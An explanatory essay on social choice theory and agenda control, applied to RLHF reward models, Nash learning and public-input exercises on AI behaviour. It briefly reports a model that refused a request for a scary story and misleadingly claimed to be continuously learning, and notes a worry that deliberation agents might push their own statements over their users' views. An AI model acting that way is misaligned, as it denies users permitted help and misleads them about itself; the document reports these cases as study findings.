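Patty and Penn think Riker and his critics all ask too little of democracy. Riker asks it only to remove bad politicians. Mackie thinks there is usually a best option, so democracy only has to find it. For Patty and Penn, democratic decisions are difficult and important because there may be no best option, in which case a group owes people a justification for its choice. If it chooses A although a majority prefers B, it has to explain why it chose A and why it did not choose B.

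Suppose that in the four-option profile the group chooses b, and someone objects that a majority prefers a. The group can answer that a majority prefers c to a, and that a majority prefers b to c. If the group chooses d, and someone objects that everyone prefers c, it has no such answer, because d beats only a, and a loses to c. The options the group can defend this way make up the uncovered set, which here consists of a, b and c.

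When majority preferences cycle among three options, they can't settle which one to choose, because the supporters of each have an equally good case. The group needs some further reason, such as cost, an earlier promise or the result of a fair lottery. Whoever controls the agenda may choose first and look for a reason afterward. Explaining the agenda before anyone knows the result would make that harder.

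An agenda setter therefore has to justify the options she left out as well as those she put forward. The superintendent who offers voters a choice between $8 million and $2 million would have to explain why $5 million isn't on the ballot. She could not publicly give the true answer, which is that including it would get her less money.

### Control by many majorities

Another response is that popular control doesn't need a single popular will. *Complexities of Majority Voting* defines majorities by people's preferences or votes on particular issues, so their members can change from one issue to the next, even though people often talk about "the majority" as one identifiable group. In *Rule by Multiple Majorities*, Ingham argues that many overlapping majorities can have control at the same time.

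The taxi example helps show how this is possible. Suppose a majority has control if the government would adopt any policy that all the majority's members liked best. Every majority can have control at once, because any two majorities share at least one member, and that person can't have two different favorites, so the government never faces conflicting demands. In the three-voter cycle, no two voters have the same favorite, but any two would get their way if they came to agree on one. In a cycle, the government could not meet a stricter test that required it to follow every majority that prefers one policy to another.

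By this test, the superintendent's voters lack control. Even if all of them wanted a budget of exactly $5 million, they couldn't get it. To meet the test, a setter must allow onto the agenda any proposal that a majority might unite behind, which is close to the equal access that Mackie recommends as a remedy for agenda control. The test doesn't limit the setter's choice when no majority shares a favorite, so it works best alongside a duty to give reasons.

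People who would form a majority also have to find each other. This creates a problem for republican philosophers, who think that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them. An abstract on PhilPeople describes a dilemma raised by critics. If citizens control officials merely because they could coordinate, then any group that could gang up on someone seems to have power over that person too, and nobody is free. If the possibility of coordination isn't enough, a large electorate may have no control over its government unless it is organized. Parties, petitions and a public record of rejected proposals make coordination easier, and an agenda setter can support or obstruct any of these.

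## Majority cycles and candidate answers in training AI on human preferences

Developers of AI language models also have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. A common training method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), relies on large numbers of votes in which people choose between two answers to the same prompt. A language model usually writes the answers and can produce an almost unlimited number of them.

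RLHF usually has four steps:

1. A language model generates two or more answers to a prompt, such as a user's question. Researchers call this *sampling*.
2. A person, the *labeler*, chooses the better of two answers. Developers collect many such choices from many people.
3. Developers use the choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a single score. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a labeler prefers x to y is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is x's score minus y's. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%.
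4. Developers train the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

Optimization can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behavior. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Suppose two answers start out equally likely, one scores 0.5 higher, and training multiplies score differences by 10 in the exponent. The trained model then gives the higher-scoring answer about 148 times as often as the other.

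### What a single score can't express

If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can agree with all three majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that, without ties, cycles are the only obstacle. If there is no cycle, the majority preferences form a ranking, and scores that follow the ranking agree with every majority.

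Matching the size of each majority is harder. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the Bradley–Terry formula requires 88% to prefer A to C. With any other percentage, the formula can't match all three majorities exactly, even when they don't form a cycle.

The same paper shows that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, but this result assumes a particular model of how labelers rank answers. In this model, each answer has a positive weight. A labeler picks a first choice at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. Equal weights give impartial culture. The result also holds for unequal weights if they stay within fixed limits and there are at least three labelers. How quickly cycles become likely can depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

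A reward model can still describe the whole population exactly under the theorem's assumptions. A labeler prefers x to y with a probability equal to x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of each weight as the score. The theorem shows that small panels judging long lists will produce cycles, but these come from drawing a limited number of labelers, not from cyclic preferences in the population. For any fixed list of answers with different weights, a large enough panel would almost always rank them by weight, without a cycle.

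### Cycles in real preference data

In Barbaro and Kurella's election surveys, only 0.06% of the sets of three parties formed a cycle, far fewer than random rankings would produce. But a language model can generate far more answers than an election has parties. If answers formed cycles at the same rate, 20 answers would contain 0.7 cycles of three on average, and 100 answers would contain about 100. Cycles could therefore be common in a long list of answers even if any three answers rarely formed one. These cycles would often do little harm, because another answer might beat all those in the cycle.

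The best data on human comparisons of AI answers come from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people vote between two models' answers to the same prompt. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, found a Condorcet winner among the models in every dataset they tested, but also found cycles among lower-ranked models. On tasks involving images, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat every other model, but Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found a cycle among three of the 20 models in an earlier set of votes.

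Some of these cycles could be chance results between models of similar quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested for this with 15,001 votes on 32 models. The best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the pairwise results unexplained. In simulated votes that followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, chance alone left 2.5% unexplained on average and rarely as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008). So there is probably a real cyclic component, but it is small. After allowing for noise, using a single score loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, where a fair coin toss gives one bit.

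These figures describe contests between models, with votes pooled across prompts and people. Xing notes that pooling can itself create cyclic patterns, because different models may be good at different things. The figures therefore do not directly estimate how often majorities cycle among answers to one prompt.

Developers sometimes use AI judges in place of people, and studies of these judges do compare individual answers. The cycles they find are in a single judge's choices, though, so they are not majority cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports such cycles in 3.3% to 8.6% of sets of three answers in one group of tests, whereas a judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce them in 25%. According to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), several other studies found that such inconsistency is common and worse in weaker judges.

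Other datasets contain cycles by design. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built its test sets from ratings of answers on several criteria, using one criterion to compare A with B and another to compare B with C. Researchers can use such data to test whether a program can learn a cycle, but not to measure how often people produce one. That would require many people to compare the same three or more answers to the same prompt, but ordinary training data cover only a small share of the possible pairs.

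### How the sampled answers affect the winner

Reward models can go against a majority even without a cycle. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate against the sampled rivals, which is a form of the Borda rule. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average, since otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher actual average therefore has a higher score.

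Suppose 60% of labelers rank three answers A ≻ B ≻ C and 40% rank them B ≻ C ≻ A. If the model samples only A and B, A wins by 60% to 40%. If it samples all three equally often, the win rates are:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although A is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of 60% of labelers. No labeler has changed their mind about A and B, and everyone prefers B to C. If we count an answer's comparison with itself as a tie, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled answers.

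In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested the same profile by training a small language model to name a favorite color, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. With two colors, RLHF trained the model to give the majority's favorite. When they added the third color, the trained model switched almost entirely to the other of the original two.

An argument for choosing B is that everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broadly acceptable answers, though critics say it favors bland ones. But B looks like a compromise only because C is there for comparison, and C may be an answer the model happened to produce.

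Very similar numbers can also arise when everyone would agree on careful reflection that A is best. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B, which is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to notice. At one setting of his model, A beats each of the others by about 60% to 40%, while B beats C by 88% to 12%. B again has the higher average, 64% to A's 60%, but here choosing it is a mistake. Xing proves that comparisons alone, however many there are, generally can't separate what people value from what they fail to notice.

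Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this leads to the Copeland rule, which would choose A here. Adding options can change the Copeland winners too.

Real reward models are further from the ideal case because they score all answers with one set of parameters, so changing one answer's score changes others. Luise Ge and her coauthors proved that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, training can rank x above y even when every labeler prefers y.

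### Near-copies of an answer

Language models often express the same answer in several ways. Suppose a model samples A in four wordings, which labelers like equally, and B and C in one wording each. C is then only a sixth of the sampled answers, and A gets the highest score again. Four wordings of B would also make A win, because B benefits from comparisons with C, and extra wordings of B make those comparisons a smaller share of the total.

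Ariel Procaccia and his coauthors proposed a correction that gives less weight to answers that have many similar answers in the sample. It represents answers as points in a space, with similar answers close together, and weights each answer by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other sampled answer. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. They proved that if people's preferences change smoothly across the space and the method includes a small extra penalty on large scores, adding a near-copy of an answer barely changes the existing scores.

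Somebody still has to decide what counts as similar. Two pieces of medical advice may differ only by the word "not", and a measure based on wording could treat them as near-copies. The correction also doesn't address the original problem with C, because B still wins if A, B and C are equally far apart and get equal weights.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a method that uses a *preference model* instead of giving each answer its own score. The model takes two answers together and predicts the chance that a person would prefer one to the other. It can represent a cycle because its prediction for A and C doesn't have to follow from its predictions for the other two pairs. Developers then train the language model to produce a distribution of answers that no other distribution beats on average.

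For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, this distribution is a maximal lottery. In the example with 60% and 40%, the lottery always gives A, whether or not the list includes C. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used a related method to train a model on a cycle of colors with equal margins. The model named each color about a third of the time, while a model trained with RLHF settled on one arbitrary color.

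Another argument for Nash learning is based on how much people value the answers, which comparisons reveal only indirectly. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Paul Gölz and his coauthors for labelers who follow the Bradley–Terry formula but value answers differently. The result concerns the ratio of the best possible answer's average value to the average value of what a method chooses, so a lower ratio is better. When labelers respond sharply to differences in value, the worst-case ratio for reward learning is at least about twice that for Nash learning. No method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a substantially better ratio than Nash learning does.

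The benefit of using a preference model that allows cycles is less clear on real data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined an ordinary score with a separate cyclic component. In one case this improved results on a standard test of reward models by 1.23%. The combined model did especially well on questions with several acceptable answers, so some of the gain may come from handling ties better.

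Nash learning also doesn't reliably protect minority views. In the example, it always gives A, which 40% of people rank last. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one, which can preserve some variety in its answers. But that variety reflects the original model's tendencies as well as people's preferences.

Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies of an answer, unlike exact copies, can change a maximal lottery, however close they are to the original. Suppose A beats B by a tiny margin, and someone adds a rewording of A that beats A but loses to B, both by the same margin. The three answers now form a cycle, and B's probability rises from zero to a third.

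### Answers the model never samples

An answer can't win a comparison if the model never generates it, just as the median voter's preferred budget can't win if the school superintendent keeps it off the ballot. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the model never samples C, Nash learning will always choose A. A preference model's predictions about answers that people never compared are guesses based on the answers they did compare.

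In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers written to reflect different values, and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within each country, but the models' English answers nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression. When four answers were sampled in the ordinary way, the set included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and one that emphasized economic and physical security 30% of the time. Someone who wanted a religious response to a message about grief might therefore never see one to vote for.

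Zhang and colleagues raised the two figures to 60% and 53% by asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They also tested four common ways of adapting a model to people's preferences. With all four, the model learned the neglected values better from these answers than from answers sampled independently, even when the independent answers came from 21 models.

However, adding more varied answers can also affect the outcome. Under standard reward learning, a new answer can change which existing answer scores highest, as C did. Whoever writes the instruction to be diverse also influences how the answers differ. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small group of decision-makers typically designs how to collect and select training data. That group acts as an agenda setter even if it never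 chooses an individual answer.

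## Who writes the options when the public is asked how AI should behave

Since 2023, AI developers have asked members of the public how their models should behave. In most of these exercises, people write short statements and vote on each other's, or rank answers that a language model has written. Someone chooses the question and supplies the first options, and someone later decides how many of the popular ones to use. Whoever makes these choices has the powers of an agenda setter and can leave out an option that most people would have preferred.

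### The public constitution of 2023

In AI training, a *constitution* is a written list of principles that a developer uses to shape a model's behavior. Anthropic had already written one for its Claude models. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which organizes public input on technology, to produce another from the views of 1,002 US adults. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

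Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers started the process with 21 *seed statements*, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned these into a constitution in four steps:

1. They removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or too unclear to understand. This left 275. One that they counted as irrelevant was "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no way to report anything.
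2. They scored the rest. Polis had sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, and a statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it times the share of the other.
3. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723, roughly what a statement gets with 85% support in both groups.
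4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The result was a list of 75 principles.

The researchers chose the cutoff because they thought their training method was more likely to work if the new constitution was about as long and dense as the old one. That is a technical reason, unrelated to how much support a principle ought to need. The median statement scored 0.70, so a somewhat longer list would have included statements that were almost as popular.

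Participants did not vote on the finished constitution, and the process did not commit Anthropic to using it in a product. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* calls the constitution "co-written by a thousand representative Americans", which leaves out how much the researchers contributed.

### Did the seeds matter?

Huang and colleagues argue that the seed statements are unlikely to have made a material difference. The final pool had 275 statements, and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds.

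Comparing the seeds with the final constitution gives a partial test. Nine of the 21 seeds (43%) are in it, either nearly word for word or merged with similar statements, including five of the seven inspired by Anthropic's constitution. A looser standard for a match would add a few more, such as the seed about conspiracy theories. The cutoff was slightly above the median score, so a little under half of all statements qualified. The seeds therefore did about as well as the other statements, which supports the authors' view.

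The researchers merged or grouped five of the nine seed statements with others on the same theme: being helpful, avoiding harm, avoiding racism and sexism, treating people equally, and not threatening humanity. The other four became principles almost entirely in the researchers' own words. They concern threatening or aggressive behavior, human rights, torture and slavery, and giving information without being confident that it is valid. Four principles out of 75 is not many, and participants might have suggested them anyway. But because the moderators removed duplicates, they may have deleted participants' statements that made the same point as a seed statement.

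The argument is weaker for the statements participants wrote. Before adding a statement, participants had to cast 30 votes, or vote on every available statement if there were fewer than 30. The first participants therefore had to vote on all 21 seeds before they could write anything. The seeds were also meant to influence what people wrote. In pilots without them, participants were often confused and submitted statements that were out of scope. We don't know whether the seeds also pushed opinion in a particular direction, because everyone in the main exercise started from the same set.

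The seeds also affected how the public's disagreements looked. Huang and colleagues give two examples of conflicting public statements that were left out of the constitution for lack of consensus, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Both are seeds, so the researchers wrote both sides. They had tagged eight of the seeds as potentially controversial. None of those eight reached the constitution, while nine of the other 13 did.

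### What organizers leave out

A different exercise gives better evidence that the first list of options matters. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 demographically representative Americans to rank statements about what mattered most in "making AI safe for the public". OpenAI was a "committed audience". According to the project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, this meant the company would join a roundtable with participants and consider and respond to the results, though it did not promise to adopt any of them.

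Participants compared two statements at a time and could add their own. The Citizens Foundation, whose platform hosted the voting, reports in *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) that participants contributed 44 of the 136 statements in the final pool, including all of the top five. If their statements had been no more popular than the others, the chance of them taking all five places would have been about 0.3%. A closed list would have missed these five, although it might have included similar statements.

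The organizers still wrote the opening of the sentence that every statement had to complete. Concerns about overbearing regulation ranked lowest. This may reflect what Americans thought, or it may reflect the opening, which was about making AI safe and was therefore awkward to complete with an argument that there are too many rules. Nobody tried a different opening to see whether the ranking changed.

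*Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) gave participants more control over the questions. The OpenAI-funded pilot involved about 1,000 volunteers. An international group first proposed priorities for governing AI. Two other groups then discussed the contentious question of whether AI should follow universal principles or adapt to local culture and law on subjects such as women's rights. The team wrote seed statements and logged its moderation decisions.

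| Group | Subject | Statements | With at least 70% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | Priorities for governing AI | 389 | 307 (79%) |
| Taiwan | Universal principles or local differences | 75 | 43 (57%) |
| Young people | Universal principles or local differences | 51 | 2 (4%) |

The broad question produced the most agreement, so an organizer who wanted to report a consensus could get one by keeping the question general. But the Taiwanese and youth groups got very different results from discussing much the same subject, so the participants mattered too.

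In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) criticizes Polis for creating "illusions of consensus" by having people vote on isolated statements. The leader of a Dutch civic association told her that his group had stopped using it because the supposed consensus statements weren't really connected to each other. This criticism also applies to the public constitution. People voted on each principle separately, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve any conflicts between principles. For example, someone can want an AI to be as helpful as possible and as law-abiding as possible without saying what it should do when it can't be both.

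### Ranking answers that a model wrote

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares public opinion with the company's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts that the company had selected. For each prompt they ranked four answers, all written by language models, and explained their choices. Three of the answers were supposed to cover different opinions about how to respond.

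Another model ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. How reassuring this is depends on how much the answers differed in quality. Suppose we count agreement pair by pair, and one of four answers is so bad that everyone puts it last. Three of the six pairs include that answer and always match. If the other three match only by chance, overall agreement is still 75%. If all four answers were good and differed only subtly, 80% would be much more impressive.

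A ranking also could not show that people wanted a fifth answer, and sampled answers create the same limitation in training. People could describe what was missing in their explanations, but somebody then had to interpret them. Researchers and a reasoning model used the rankings and explanations to propose changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal review accepted some, postponed others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Participants differed most from the Model Spec on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

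OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the study's feedback, that the sample was small and limited to people who could read English, and that participants judged answers without weighing trade-offs between principles. It also did not check its final proposals with the participants, so it may have misread what they wanted.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports another part of the same study. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six pre-written criteria for a good response, from −10 to 10. They could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw these.

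A write-in criterion therefore had only one person's rating. In one version of the scoring, a criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a pre-written criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as a write-in with the same average rating. This doesn't necessarily favor the pre-written criteria overall, since people probably give their own ideas high ratings. But it would have been fairer to show the write-ins to later participants, as Polis does. Hitzig and colleagues also acknowledge that the pre-written criteria may have anchored people's responses.

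### When AI agents write the options

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps groups find common ground, gives a language model a larger role. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model reads the members' opinions and writes 16 possible group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system keeps only the predicted winner. The system does this four times, and the members rank the four winners without ever seeing the other 60 statements.

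Chooi and her or his coauthors want to give minorities a veto.

Under Chooi and colleagues' proposed rule, 30% of the participants could block a statement if they all preferred at least 70% of the possible statements to it. The possible statements are the ones an AI model tends to generate, so whoever tunes the model affects how strong the veto is. Suppose the minority prefers 75% of the model's output to some statement. If a developer retrains the model and that share falls to 60%, the minority can no longer block the statement, even though nobody has changed their mind. In simulations, AI-written compromises did significantly worse than the researchers' method when the model was poorly matched to the population.

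AI agents can also stand in for the participants. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where an agent interviews its user and then takes part in discussions while the user is away. The agents write candidate statements and rank them. The platform then selects the group's statement using the Schulze method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one.

Low and his coauthors worried that agents would write statements to win rather than to represent their users. They compared the platform with nine other methods on ten discussions. Two AI judges rated the platform's statements the most representative, but the users did not judge them. A bigger problem may be that the agents sound alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Opinions were more varied when the agent had interviewed its user about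 the topic, but there were only 33 of those. Users could correct their agents, but only eight of 91 had ever revised an opinion.

The platform's rule for late statements could also affect the result. It places a new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider. Suppose there are three statements, none of them the first choice of half the agents or more. If a fourth enters in second place on every ranking, most rankings place it above each of the others, so it becomes the Condorcet winner before the other agents have evaluated it. This is only a possibility, and is less likely when there are many statements.

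In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how agents gain influence. They first had agents write open-ended policies on behalf of simulated people. The agents agreed as soon as the rules allowed. The researchers then gave them the harder task of dividing a budget among four fixed priorities, where more for one meant less for another. On privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

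In 5,947 of these simulated discussions, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions and speaking order. They measured influence by how much the final budget overlapped with the one each simulated person wanted. If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the final budget had four equal shares, the overlap would be 80%. Agents had more influence if they spoke later, wrote longer messages, were less cooperative or asked for specific numbers. Exaggerating those numbers worked less well than stating them plainly. Influence also depended on the choice of language model.

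Because the researchers assigned these features at random, there is strong evidence that the features caused the differences in influence, at least among simulated people. Another AI model redrafted the budget as the discussion went on, which may help explain the advantage of speaking late. The researchers also tried the process with 746 real participants. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI system wrote the policy. These ratings don't show whether the four priorities were the right ones to offer.

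### Who controlled each stage

| Exercise | Who chose the question | Who wrote the options | Who could remove options | Who set the cutoff or selection rule | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | Researchers | Participants and researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers, with Anthropic controlling its products |
| Risk ranking for OpenAI, 2023 | Organizers | Participants and organizers | Organizers | Organizers | OpenAI |
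| Recursive Public, 2023 | Participants set priorities, organizers ran the follow-up | Participants and organizers | Organizers | Organizers | No binding decision followed |
| OpenAI answer rankings, 2025 | OpenAI | Language models | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Habermolt, 2026 | Whoever started the discussion | Users' agents | Users, for their own agents' contributions | Platform designers | No binding decision followed |
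| Pluralistic agents, 2026 | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers, with an AI model writing the budget | No binding decision followed |

None of this shows that an organizer deliberately chose options to get a particular result. The 2023 risk ranking shows that an organizer's list can miss what people care about most, and the Google DeepMind simulations show that the format of a discussion can shift its outcome. But no one has tested whether the seeds in the public constitution favored certain views, or whether OpenAI's pre-written criteria changed what people asked for.

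### Checking the options

Organizers could test for such effects by randomly splitting, say, 1,000 people into two groups, giving each group different starting options, and comparing the results. If both groups produced much the same principles, the starting options would matter little. Reanalyzing old votes is cheaper and can show the effect of a different cutoff, but it can't show what people would have written if they had seen other starting options.

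Reanalysis requires published data. Huang and colleagues released anonymized data and the code they used to create the constitution. Hitzig and colleagues released a full set of about 15,000 criteria and a shorter list of up to four per prompt, so others can check what the shorter list left out. The full set still excludes criteria that language models classified as unclear, irrelevant or unusable. Publishing those too, with the reason for each removal, would let people check the first round of filtering.

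Another safeguard is to audit the options before using them. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit method for events where participants propose questions for a panel of experts and a moderator chooses a few. It uses a standard called *justified representation*: if the experts answer ten questions, any tenth of the participants who share a concern should have at least one question that reflects it. The researchers didn't know how much each participant valued each question, so they estimated it from how similar the question was to the one the participant had proposed.

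The audit covered 12 sessions, including four from forums on AI chatbots and agents that Meta held in 2023 and 2024. The moderators' choices failed the test in six of the 12, including two of the four on AI. In the worst case, the data included 293 participants and the moderators chose 11 questions, so a group of 27 was large enough to deserve one. About 60 people had questions that were all closer to a single omitted question than to any of the 11 chosen. Questions picked at random would have done better on average.

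AI-written lists were usually more representative than the moderators' lists. In the other 2023 session on chatbots, however, the moderators' list passed the test while the average AI-written list narrowly failed. Lists that an optimization program selected from the participants' own questions passed every time.

The audit compares the chosen questions only with those that participants proposed, so it can't detect a concern that nobody raised. Open submission helps with this. The audit also depends on a measure of text similarity, which may not capture what people care about. Asking participants to rate the final list would help with that.

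### The case for expert filtering

Some filtering is necessary, because nobody can vote on a thousand statements, many of them duplicates, and participants shouldn't have to read abuse. Experts may also know that a popular principle would have effects its supporters didn't intend. The public constitution included a principle favoring responses that show learning from mistakes. When the researchers asked the resulting model whether it could learn new things, it produced the misleading answer that it was continuously learning and improving. Another principle favored the least scary response, and the model refused a request for a scary story. An expert could have caught both problems by testing the principles on examples before training.

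OpenAI also has another argument for reviewing the results. A participant who ranks four answers to one prompt sees a single conversation, but the company has to consider the effect of its model giving millions of people the same kind of answer. A response that seems harmless once could help someone run a mass manipulation campaign. The people affected may also include children, whose safety participants weren't asked to consider when judging sexual content.

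These arguments justify removing duplicate or unintelligible statements and rejecting principles that would be dangerous or impossible to apply. They don't justify removing unpopular opinions before the vote, because voters can reject those themselves, as they did with the suggestion that AI should be an ordained minister. When experts object to the substance of a proposal, it is usually better to let people vote on it and have the developer explain any refusal afterward. People can then see what the public wanted and judge the developer's reasons.
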